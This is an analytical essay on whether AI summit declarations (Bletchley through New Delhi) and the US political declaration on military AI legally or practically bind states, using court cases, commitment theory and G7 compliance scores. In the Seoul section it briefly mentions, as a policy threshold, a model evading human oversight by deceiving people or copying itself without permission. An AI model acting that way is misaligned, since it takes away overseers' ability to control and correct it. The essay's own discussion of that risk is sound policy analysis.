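# Do intergovernmental AI declarations bind states? From Bletchley to Paris

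## What it takes for a state to bind itself

An intergovernmental declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) is a joint statement in which governments set out common aims for the technology. A series of international AI summits has produced four: the Bletchley Declaration (2023), the Seoul Declaration (2024), the Paris statement (2025) and the New Delhi declaration (2026). The United States has led another, on military AI, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has drawn up an AI convention, which is a treaty. Do any of these texts make it harder for a state to change course later, in law or in practice?

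Whether a declaration binds a state in law is a separate question from whether the state follows it in practice. A government can owe a legal duty that nobody enforces, and it can keep a promise that has no legal force because breaking it would be embarrassing or expensive.

### The legal test

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the basic rules. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". The parties must intend international law to govern the agreement. States can also make treaties with international organisations. Under Article 26, states must perform in good faith every treaty in force to which they are parties, and under Article 27 they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

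Many treaties take effect in stages. Signature shows that a state intends to join, but does not yet bind it to the main duties. Ratification is the state's formal consent to those duties. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, usually after a set number have ratified. A government backs a declaration through an endorsement, a public statement of support that has no fixed legal form and involves none of these stages.

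The phrase "governed by international law" is the difficult part of the definition. An agreement falls under international law if the states that made it intended to create legal duties, and its title does not settle whether they did. Judges have had to look for that intention in documents that seemed unlikely to show it.

On 31 May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and gave journalists a joint communiqué, which nobody had signed or initialled. In it they stated that they had "decided" that their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf should go to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Greece later sued Turkey, relying on the communiqué. The International Court of Justice (1978) did not reject the communiqué because of its form, since it knew of no rule that stops a communiqué from being an international agreement.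 It considered the wording and the circumstances, and the circumstances counted against Greece. Turkey had said for months that it would go to court only jointly, under a special agreement still to be negotiated, and Greek diplomats had themselves called such an agreement "necessary". The judges found, by twelve votes to two, that they had no jurisdiction.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain* the same test gave the opposite result, although the document looked hardly more formal. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of their talks at a Gulf summit in Doha. Saudi mediation would continue until May 1991, after which the parties could take their territorial dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain's minister objected that he had meant to sign only a record of a political understanding, and that his country's constitution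 would not have let him do more. The Court (1994) declined to consider what either minister had intended. It held that they had signed a text listing commitments their governments accepted, and that such a text creates rights and obligations. Intention in this area of law therefore means what the words and the setting show, even if a minister privately believed the text was only political.

A state can even bind itself without another state's agreement. New Zealand had sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Between June and October 1974, the French president and his ministers repeatedly and publicly announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice (1974) held in the *Nuclear Tests* case that these statements, taken together, put France under a legal obligation. No other state had to accept them, reply to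 them or give anything in return. It was enough that France made them publicly and intended to be bound. In an early note, France had promised to end the tests only "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand read as an escape clause, but the later statements did not include that qualification.

In principle, then, a head of government could bind a country with a statement at an AI summit. But under the judgment, judges must interpret a statement restrictively if it would limit a state's freedom of action. France had renounced a specific activity from a specific date, whereas a leader who tells a summit that AI ought to be safe and inclusive has not renounced anything a court could identify.

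Calling a text a convention does not make it binding either. In the International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), Gabon relied on a "Convention" that, by its account, the two countries' presidents had signed in 1974. Its ten articles included one that ceded territory, and the United Nations had published it in its official treaty series. The judges held that it was not a treaty. Some clauses seemed to make the main undertakings depend on further agreements, neither state had ever carried the text out, and neither had mentioned it in negotiations between 1979 and 2003 over the questions it was supposed to have settled. In a 1994 case, Bahrain had also argued from later conduct and lost, but there the judges thought the wording clear.

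Governments that want to avoid this uncertainty can state in a text that it creates no legal duties. The result is a non-binding instrument, also called soft law or a political declaration. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, is now drafting conclusions on such texts. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the commission's drafting committee regards an express clause of this kind as "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The committee included "normally" because other provisions might contradict the clause, and because some members worried that a firm presumption would give governments carte blanche. A non-binding text can still matter legally, since it can count as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined.

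### Promises that are costly to break

Legal form determines a state's obligations, but not whether the state will meet them once doing so harms its interests, because no world government can compel it. A useful concept here is the commitment device, a step that makes it impossible or damaging for the actor who takes it to change course later.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s while thinking about nuclear threats. As Reiter (2025) explains in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the United States threatened nuclear war to protect its allies, but carrying out the threat would have been suicidal, so Moscow had reason to doubt it. Schelling's solution was for a government to tie its own hands and leave itself "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army,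 but its destruction would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Schelling saw alliance treaties as a similar kind of commitment, because a government that deserts one ally damages its reputation with the rest.

A government can also make its intentions believable by paying in advance. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls this sinking costs, and gives mobilising troops as an example. It separates this from tying hands, where leaders create consequences that they will suffer only if they later back down, such as the anger of voters at home. A government that spends heavily on a public institute for testing AI models has sunk a cost. The spending is decent evidence of what the government wants today, but the money is gone whether or not it later changes its mind. Endorsing a declaration requires almost nothing at the outset, so any binding effect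 must come from the consequences of going back on it.

Reiter doubts that states tie their hands very often. He argues that they prefer flexible commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. His evidence comes mostly from Cold War crises, where the stakes were unusual, and it applies to AI only by analogy. Still, governments that cannot tell what AI will look like in two years may also want flexibility.

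How large does the price of breaking a pledge have to be? Let *G* be what a state gains by breaking it, *p* the chance that others detect the breach, and *C* the cost to the state if they do. The state keeps a pledge against its own interest when

*G* < *p* × *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has promised that outside experts will test every powerful AI model before its release. Skipping the tests for one favoured company would be worth 10 to the government. It has a 20% chance of being caught and would lose 30 if caught, so its expected loss is 6 and it skips the tests. If inspectors gain access and the chance of being caught rises to 50%, the expected loss becomes 15 and the government keeps its promise. Without the inspectors, other countries would have to raise the loss from being caught above 50 to get the same result.

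This model is crude because it treats a government as a single calculating actor and leaves out habit, honour, and officials who follow the rules because they are the rules. Detection, as measured by *p*, also requires others to be able both to see what a state did and to agree that it was a breach. If the promise is vague enough, *p* is close to zero even when the state acts openly.

### Compliance is not constraint

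Compliance is behaviour that matches what a text calls for, whatever the reason. Constraint is the part of compliance that would not have happened without the text. A state that promises to keep doing what it would have done anyway will comply fully without being constrained.

In the 1990s, political scientists and lawyers argued about whether treaties need enforcement. The "managerial" school had found that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes them when they don't. Its best-known members, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment was largely irrelevant to compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras.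 She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, if states sign only treaties they expect to keep without trouble, a high rate of compliance shows little about what would happen under a demanding one.

Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to measure a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it moves states from the course they would otherwise have taken. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. They suggested using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend before it, as a rough stand-in. They also modelled two countries with tariffs of 100% that agree to lower them, where each can punish cheating by suspending cooperation for a while. A cut of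 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a punishment that never ends cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is the same as in the inequality above, that a state must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from cheating.

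The managerial school attributes most breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments' lack of money or staff to do what they promised, or to social and economic changes that nobody controlled, rather than to calculation. It argues that punishing such failures is burdensome and can set off rounds of retaliation that do more harm than the breach. It recommends clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness instead. Chayes and Chayes added that a high chance of discovery can deter even a deliberate cheat without any sanction, because it reduces the gain from cheating. In terms of the inequality, openness can shrink *G* as well as raise *p*.

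This means that the absence of penalties is not enough to dismiss a text. It does not answer the worry about easy pieces, which is about how to interpret the compliance record, not how to treat states that break their commitments. Both schools would predict high compliance with an undemanding AI declaration, so finding it would not show which school is right.

### What a score of 94% measures

A pledge by the G7, a group of seven large democracies plus the European Union, illustrates the difficulty. At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders pledged to try to ensure that AI promotes inclusiveness and "equal opportunities in the world of work". The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, checks each year whether members have carried out a selection of their promises. Its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar,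 2025) gives this pledge a compliance score of 94%.

The figure comes from a three-point scale that scores full compliance as +1, partial compliance as 0 and non-compliance as −1. Seven of the eight members scored +1 and France scored 0. The average is 0.88, which converts to 94% on a scale where 0 equals 50%. The coding rule for this pledge was:

| Score | What a member had to do between June 2024 and May 2025 |
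|---|---|
| +1 | At least four "strong actions" towards inclusive and equal AI-based opportunities at work |
| 0 | One to three strong actions, or several weak ones |
| −1 | No strong action and fewer than four weak ones, or action against the pledge, or support for AI at work with nothing for inclusiveness |

The list of strong actions is generous. It includes funding research on how AI will change work, setting up retraining programmes, adding AI to school curricula and working with companies on AI-based opportunities. Attending a meeting on AI and work counts as a weak action. A rich country with ministries of education, labour and industry would very likely take four strong actions in eleven months even without a summit.

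More important, the rule has no baseline. Analysts count what a government did after the summit without having to subtract what it was already doing or had already planned. A country that took six strong actions in the year before the summit and six in the year after would get full marks, even if the pledge changed nothing. A country that took none before and three after, all because of the pledge, would get only half marks. To estimate constraint, analysts would need to compare each member with its own earlier record or with similar countries that made no promise, or find evidence that officials changed a decision because of the pledge.

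Compliance scores are still useful because they show whether governments acted in line with their words, and a low score can reveal a pledge that leaders dropped. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% on the G7's AI pledges since 2018, against 78% for all subjects, and infers that governments do at home what their leaders promised together. But the AI average rests on four assessed pledges out of more than a hundred, and it doesn't show that governments acted because they had promised to.

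For the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, found average compliance of 80% across the 20 pledges they assessed, out of 148, down from 92% the year before. Two pledges on adopting AI, in small firms and in energy systems, scored 88% each. Pledges to enhance border management and to work with poorer countries on "quality infrastructure" scored 100%. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to produce something specific, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with a set of minimum criteria. One contrast proves little, but it is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues, which would predict higher compliance with easier pledges.

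### Five questions for any text

The court cases, the inequality and the trouble with scores suggest five questions to put to each of the AI texts.

1. Does it state a duty? Judges look for commitments that governments have accepted. Shared concerns and hopes give them nothing to apply.
2. Is the duty precise? People who disagree about the policy should still be able to agree on whether a given act breaks the promise. An end to atmospheric nuclear tests passes this test, and "inclusiveness" at work does not.
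3. Can others see a breach? This is the matter of verification, a procedure by which others can check whether a state keeps its word. A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide, whereas what happens to an AI model before its release may be known only to the company and a few officials.
4. What does a breach cost? The bill might come from a court, from other governments or from voters. It might also never come.
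5. How easy is exit? A state that can leave cheaply has no need to risk *p* × *C* at all, because it can withdraw first and then do as it likes.

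## The summit declarations: Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The four summit texts are much the same on two of the five questions. States can leave at will, because the texts have no withdrawal clauses and set up nothing to withdraw from. No court or inspectorate enforces them, so any consequences for a breach must come from other governments, the press or voters. The texts differ more in whether they contain a duty, how precise it is, and whether outsiders could see a government break it.

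### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) backed it at the summit. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

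It was an achievement for Washington and Beijing to agree on a description of the danger, but the declaration commits them to very little. The governments "affirm" that AI should be safe and that companies building frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They "encourage" those companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The strongest verb is "resolve", and the governments resolve to cooperate, support research and keep talking. In the clause closest to a duty to act on frontier risks, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrase "as appropriate" appears three times in the declaration and "where appropriate" twice, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

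The document is unsigned and ends with a list of countries under the words "The countries represented were". The lack of signatures would not settle its legal status, as the Greek-Turkish communiqué shows, but a judge would find hardly any commitments that the states had accepted.

The governments also agreed to an agenda that included "building respective risk-based policies". In 2024, a new government in Britain, the summit's host, promised to regulate the development of frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had yet to do so. The delay did not breach the declaration, which sets no deadline for such policies and allows approaches to differ with "national circumstances". The only item with a date was the hope of "meeting again in 2024", and the governments did meet that year.

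### Seoul, May 2024, and the threshold pledge

The Seoul summit produced separate texts for leaders and ministers, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes an earlier session at Bletchley where the same group met with AI companies, without China. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement. China was again absent, as were Brazil and Ireland, which had both backed the Bletchley text.

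The leaders wrote that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. This promise is easy to keep because the work is already happening. In an annex, the leaders also stated a "shared ambition" to develop an international network to speed up the science of AI safety.

Paragraph W3 of the ministers' statement contains the most testable pledge in the series. The ministers "plan" to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

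Elsewhere in the statement they had already named two candidates. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They still had to say how much of either would be too much. A hypothetical threshold would be that beginners using the model complete a dangerous laboratory procedure twice as often as beginners using only a search engine.

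On the five questions, W3 does better than anything in the Bletchley text, though still not well:

- **Duty:** The ministers promised a plan with an ambition attached, so a government that tried and failed would have kept its word.
- **Precision:** They named a subject, a product and a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. They did not name anyone to write the proposals or to consider them.
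- **Visibility:** They did not promise to publish anything.
- **Cost and exit:** A government that lost interest could stop attending meetings.

The wording looks deliberate. The ministers used "plan" and "ambition" for the only item that had a product and a date. They wrote that they are "committed" four times in the same statement, each time to something nobody could measure, such as promoting AI education or supporting an environment conducive to innovation.

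Neither the statement that governments endorsed in Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues (January 2025), reviewed the promises made at earlier summits. It asked for progress reports on a scientific report on AI risks, the network of institutes, and the safety frameworks that companies had promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It did not list any threshold proposals from governments. This does not prove that there were none, because officials may have exchanged drafts in private. W3 is also loose enough that outsiders could dispute whether a given document fulfilled it, which is a serious defect in a pledge that is supposed to be testable.

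Some governments did have thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to the US executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, which both single out models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Belfield describes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the emerging standard. But regulators use computing power as a stand-in for the thresholds in W3, because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained.

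The pledge cannot have caused the American threshold either, because President Biden issued the order that set it in October 2023, seven months before the Seoul summit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, three weeks before the W3 deadline. The revocation did not break the pledge, which covered proposals, not laws.

### Paris, February 2025

The third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a much wider agenda that included jobs, culture and energy. On 11 February the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as backing the summit's statement. The list included China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Four other countries from the original Bletchley list were also missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

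The Paris statement consists mostly of priorities, such as narrowing digital divides and making AI sustainable. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that it covers only civil uses of AI. On safety, the governments "commend" the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. In the firmest clause, they reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. The UN General Assembly established both in August 2025, so the commitment was fully met. But governments had already made it in the UN's Global Digital Compact, five months before Paris, so it is hard to see what the summit statement added.

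EU officials classified the summit statement as non-binding. The European Commission needed approval from the Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote, before it could endorse the statement for the Union. The European Parliament has no role in this procedure. The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) is labelled "Approval of an NBI" and records the Commission's explanation that the summit statements would be a "non-binding instrument". The European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024) defines that term as a document recording an understanding "without giving rise to rights or binding obligations". EU drafters should avoid or minimise words such as "shall", "agree", "undertake" and "commit", along with clauses on entry into force or the settlement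 of disputes.

The member states still read the text closely. They discussed drafts at three meetings in January, and according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), all of them had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. Italy attached a reservation saying it would decide later whether to join a "Public Interest AI Platform" mentioned in the statement, because it did not yet have enough details. The reservation suggests that Italy did not consider the text meaningless.

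### Why refuse a text that does not bind?

The Law Gazette reported that the American government gave no official reasons for refusing. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that overregulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to BusinessCloud. He also warned that technology partnerships with authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. China was among the statement's supporters.

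Britain made nearly the opposite objection, that the text was too thin. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", according to Computer Weekly. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the two objections almost word for word. She added that the government had agreed with much of the text and had backed other Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

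These refusals are some evidence that governments expect endorsing statements they dislike to harm them politically. That harm need not come from breaking a promise later. An American administration hostile to AI regulation would have had to defend the statement to its own supporters the day it signed.

Britain's reasons are harder to determine. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The government may have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington, although Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US." If so, the American refusal deterred Britain from endorsing, and the text had little to do with it.

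Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement also drew criticism. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, issued a press release titled *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Ministers were still answering questions about the refusal in Parliament five months later. The damage to Britain's credibility does not seem to have been great, since it became coordinator of the international network of institutes in December 2025.

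None of this measures *C*, what a government loses by breaking a pledge it has made. To measure that, we would want a case where a government endorsed a summit text, plainly went against it and suffered as a result. Such cases are hard to find because the texts contain so little that a government could plainly go against.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both declined to sign the Paris declaration, joined the New Delhi declaration a year later. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted the nonbinding declaration as of 21 February 2026. The total reached 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi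 Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) also includes the United Kingdom, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

The text they could all accept contains the word "voluntary" ten times. It covers a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guiding principles. The governments mostly just "take note" of these initiatives, which does not oblige them to join. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, although there is a section on security. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had discussed many dangers urgently in the corridors but these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

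At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI. His speech did not contradict his government's endorsement of the declaration, which indicates how little it required.

| Text | Endorsers on the date given | US | China | UK | Promise with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU (2 November 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another meeting in 2024 |
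| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Another summit, in France |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025) | No | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi | 91 countries and organisations (24 February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

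After Seoul, the list of endorsers grew while the commitments weakened. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since more states can join an agreement that requires less of them. Another explanation is that the later hosts wanted large summits on broad themes and invited far more countries. A text about sharing the benefits of AI also appeals to more governments than one about frontier models that few of them have.

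### The report and the institutes

The summits' effects may matter more than the declarations' wording. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote before the Paris summit that the series had already driven governments and companies to act, with results including an international scientific report, national safety institutes and the companies' pledges. They also argued that regular meetings keep participants accountable, because each summit gives them an occasion to show progress on the last one's promises.

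The report is the clearest success. It began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, where the ministers looked forward to a final one before the Paris summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The ministers had set the same deadline for the threshold proposals, but the report already had a chair and a team of writers. It also required less of governments, which can welcome a report on AI risks without acting on them.

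The declarations did not create the national AI safety institutes. Britain launched its institute, and the United States announced one, around the time of the Bletchley summit, but the Bletchley Declaration does not mention them. The international network is more plausibly a product of the summits. Its founding members stated in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024) that they were building on the annex to the Seoul Declaration. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They planned to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common testing practices and shared ways to interpret the results, and involve countries from every region.

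Within thirteen months, governments had changed the name of the British institute, the American one and the network:

- In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the UK government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The new mission concentrated on national security and crime, and left out bias and freedom of speech.
- In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome.
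- In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) picked out the missing word.

The network is still active. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed all ten founding members, including the United States. They had met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance is useful and delivers part of what the members planned in 2024.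 But as the institute describes it, the guidance covers how to measure a model and does not address the subject of the threshold pledge, which was what results should count as too dangerous.

Arguably, these bodies commit governments more than the declarations do. A government that closes an institute loses its staff, expertise and foreign partners. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement and revoked its predecessor's order on AI, yet it kept an institute and stayed in the network. It may have thought it would lose more by abolishing the institute than by redirecting it.

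The case against is stronger on the present evidence. The British and American governments each rewrote their institute's mission without needing anyone's permission, and neither suffered visible consequences abroad. In Fearon's terms, the money already spent on the institutes is only a sunk cost. The United States has kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, which complies with the spirit of Seoul, but it has its own national security reasons to do that. It would be better evidence of constraint if a government wanted to drop a safety task but kept it because the other members of the network objected.

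## The US-led declaration on military AI

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page list of good practices for armed forces that use AI. The US State Department published a first version on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, and a revised version with other governments that November. The declaration is a better test of whether such texts can bind states than the summit declarations are, because its endorsers promised specific actions within their own militaries, and because the US administration that wrote it was replaced in January 2025 by one with little enthusiasm for such agreements.

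### What endorsers promise

The endorsing states "believe" that militaries should adopt ten measures. The most important are:

- **Legal review.** States should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" so that their forces use AI in line with the international law that already applies to them.
- **Senior oversight.** Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons.
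- **Testing.** Systems should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout their lives. If a system goes on learning after deployment, states should make sure that its safety features have not degraded.
- **Switching off.** States should have safeguards for systems that behave in unintended ways, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" them.

The declaration uses "should" for its ten measures, then switches to "will". The endorsing states "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and keep talking to one another. "Will implement" is firmer than anything in the summit declarations.

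The declaration creates no legal duty. The text has no clause ruling one out, but its title includes the word "political", and an American fact sheet describes it as "non-legally binding guidelines". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, confirm that it adds nothing to the endorsers' obligations under international law. Both were Pentagon officials, and Steene had helped to develop the declaration. They also explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and promotion software as well as weapons.

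### From twelve measures to ten

The United States had still not announced any endorsers by October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an American international law journal. It negotiated over the wording to win endorsements. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve measures in the February version, so readers can compare them with the revised version.

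| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them | No mention |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care"; judgment appears only under training |
| Switching off | States build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Deactivation is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
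| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence AI | "All" is gone, but oversight should be effective |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them, and release "appropriate information" |
| Documentation | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own defence staff |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

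Some of the changes were improvements. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, welcomes the new transparency requirement and the new warning about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. The revision also moved the commitment to further talks from what states "should" do to what they "will" do, though Depp mistakenly writes that the revision abandoned it.

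The nuclear passage was the biggest loss, and probably the most precise sentence in the February text. According to Depp, it was removed because many of the states considering whether to join did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing on limits to them. The removal had little practical effect, because the United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint statement with Britain and France, the only other nuclear powers that endorsed the declaration.

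### Who endorsed it

Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. In mid-November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States. By March 2024 the total was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

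More than half of the endorsing states were European, but they also included Singapore, Morocco, Malawi and Libya. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration, nor did India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons. Norway, a NATO ally, had not endorsed it as of March 2024. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* quotes analysts who thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

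### Could an outsider see a breach?

The words "appropriate" and "appropriately" occur ten times in the declaration's two pages. An army might buy software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage, then skip half of the planned tests to have it ready for an offensive. The army could argue that the shorter programme was appropriate in wartime. Other governments would probably not hear about the skipped tests. If the software later mistook a bus for a troop carrier, they might learn of the strike, but it would not show that the tests had been cut, because well-tested software makes mistakes too.

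The drafters did not try to give outsiders a way to verify compliance. Only a state's "relevant defense personnel" need to be able to audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks state that the measure is not meant to let anyone outside that state's defence establishment do so. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the declaration does not provide for inspectors. States promise to release "appropriate information", but the declaration does not specify a format, deadline or recipient.

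Endorsers could still have reported to one another, and they did meet. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes a meeting of 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers outside Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. They set up three working groups, one led by the United States and Bahrain on testing and safeguards, one by Canada and Portugal on training and documentation, and one by Austria on legal reviews and senior oversight. A Pentagon official showed the delegates an online toolkit for responsible AI. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, said it was important that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

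These talks took place behind closed doors so that governments could discuss their difficulties. The privacy may well have made the talks more useful. But American officials afterwards told Breaking Defense about plans and tools, not about which states had carried out which measures. In the earlier inequality, *p*, the chance that others detect a breach, is close to zero for nearly everything in the declaration.

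The consequences of a breach are just as doubtful. When the first version appeared, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, objected that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and "then violate them with impunity" (quoted in Suresh (2023), *Debate About Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Depp suggests that allies may refuse to operate alongside autonomous systems they consider unsafe, which would matter a good deal to Washington. However, allies would presumably shun an unsafe system whether or not its owner had endorsed the declaration. The declaration has no exit procedure, and a government can stop taking part at any time.

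### Did it hold the United States?

The endorsers planned to meet again in 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written in February 2026, reports that the process stopped with the change of administration. The United States does not seem to have reaffirmed the declaration or formally withdrawn from it.

In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and limits constraints on AI to a standard of "any lawful use".

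None of this breaches the ten measures, since a military can dislike the vocabulary of responsible AI and still test its systems. The declaration also does not restrict how many autonomous weapons a state builds, so an endorser is free to set up a command for them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*), and a Pentagon memo set deadlines for it exactly two months later.

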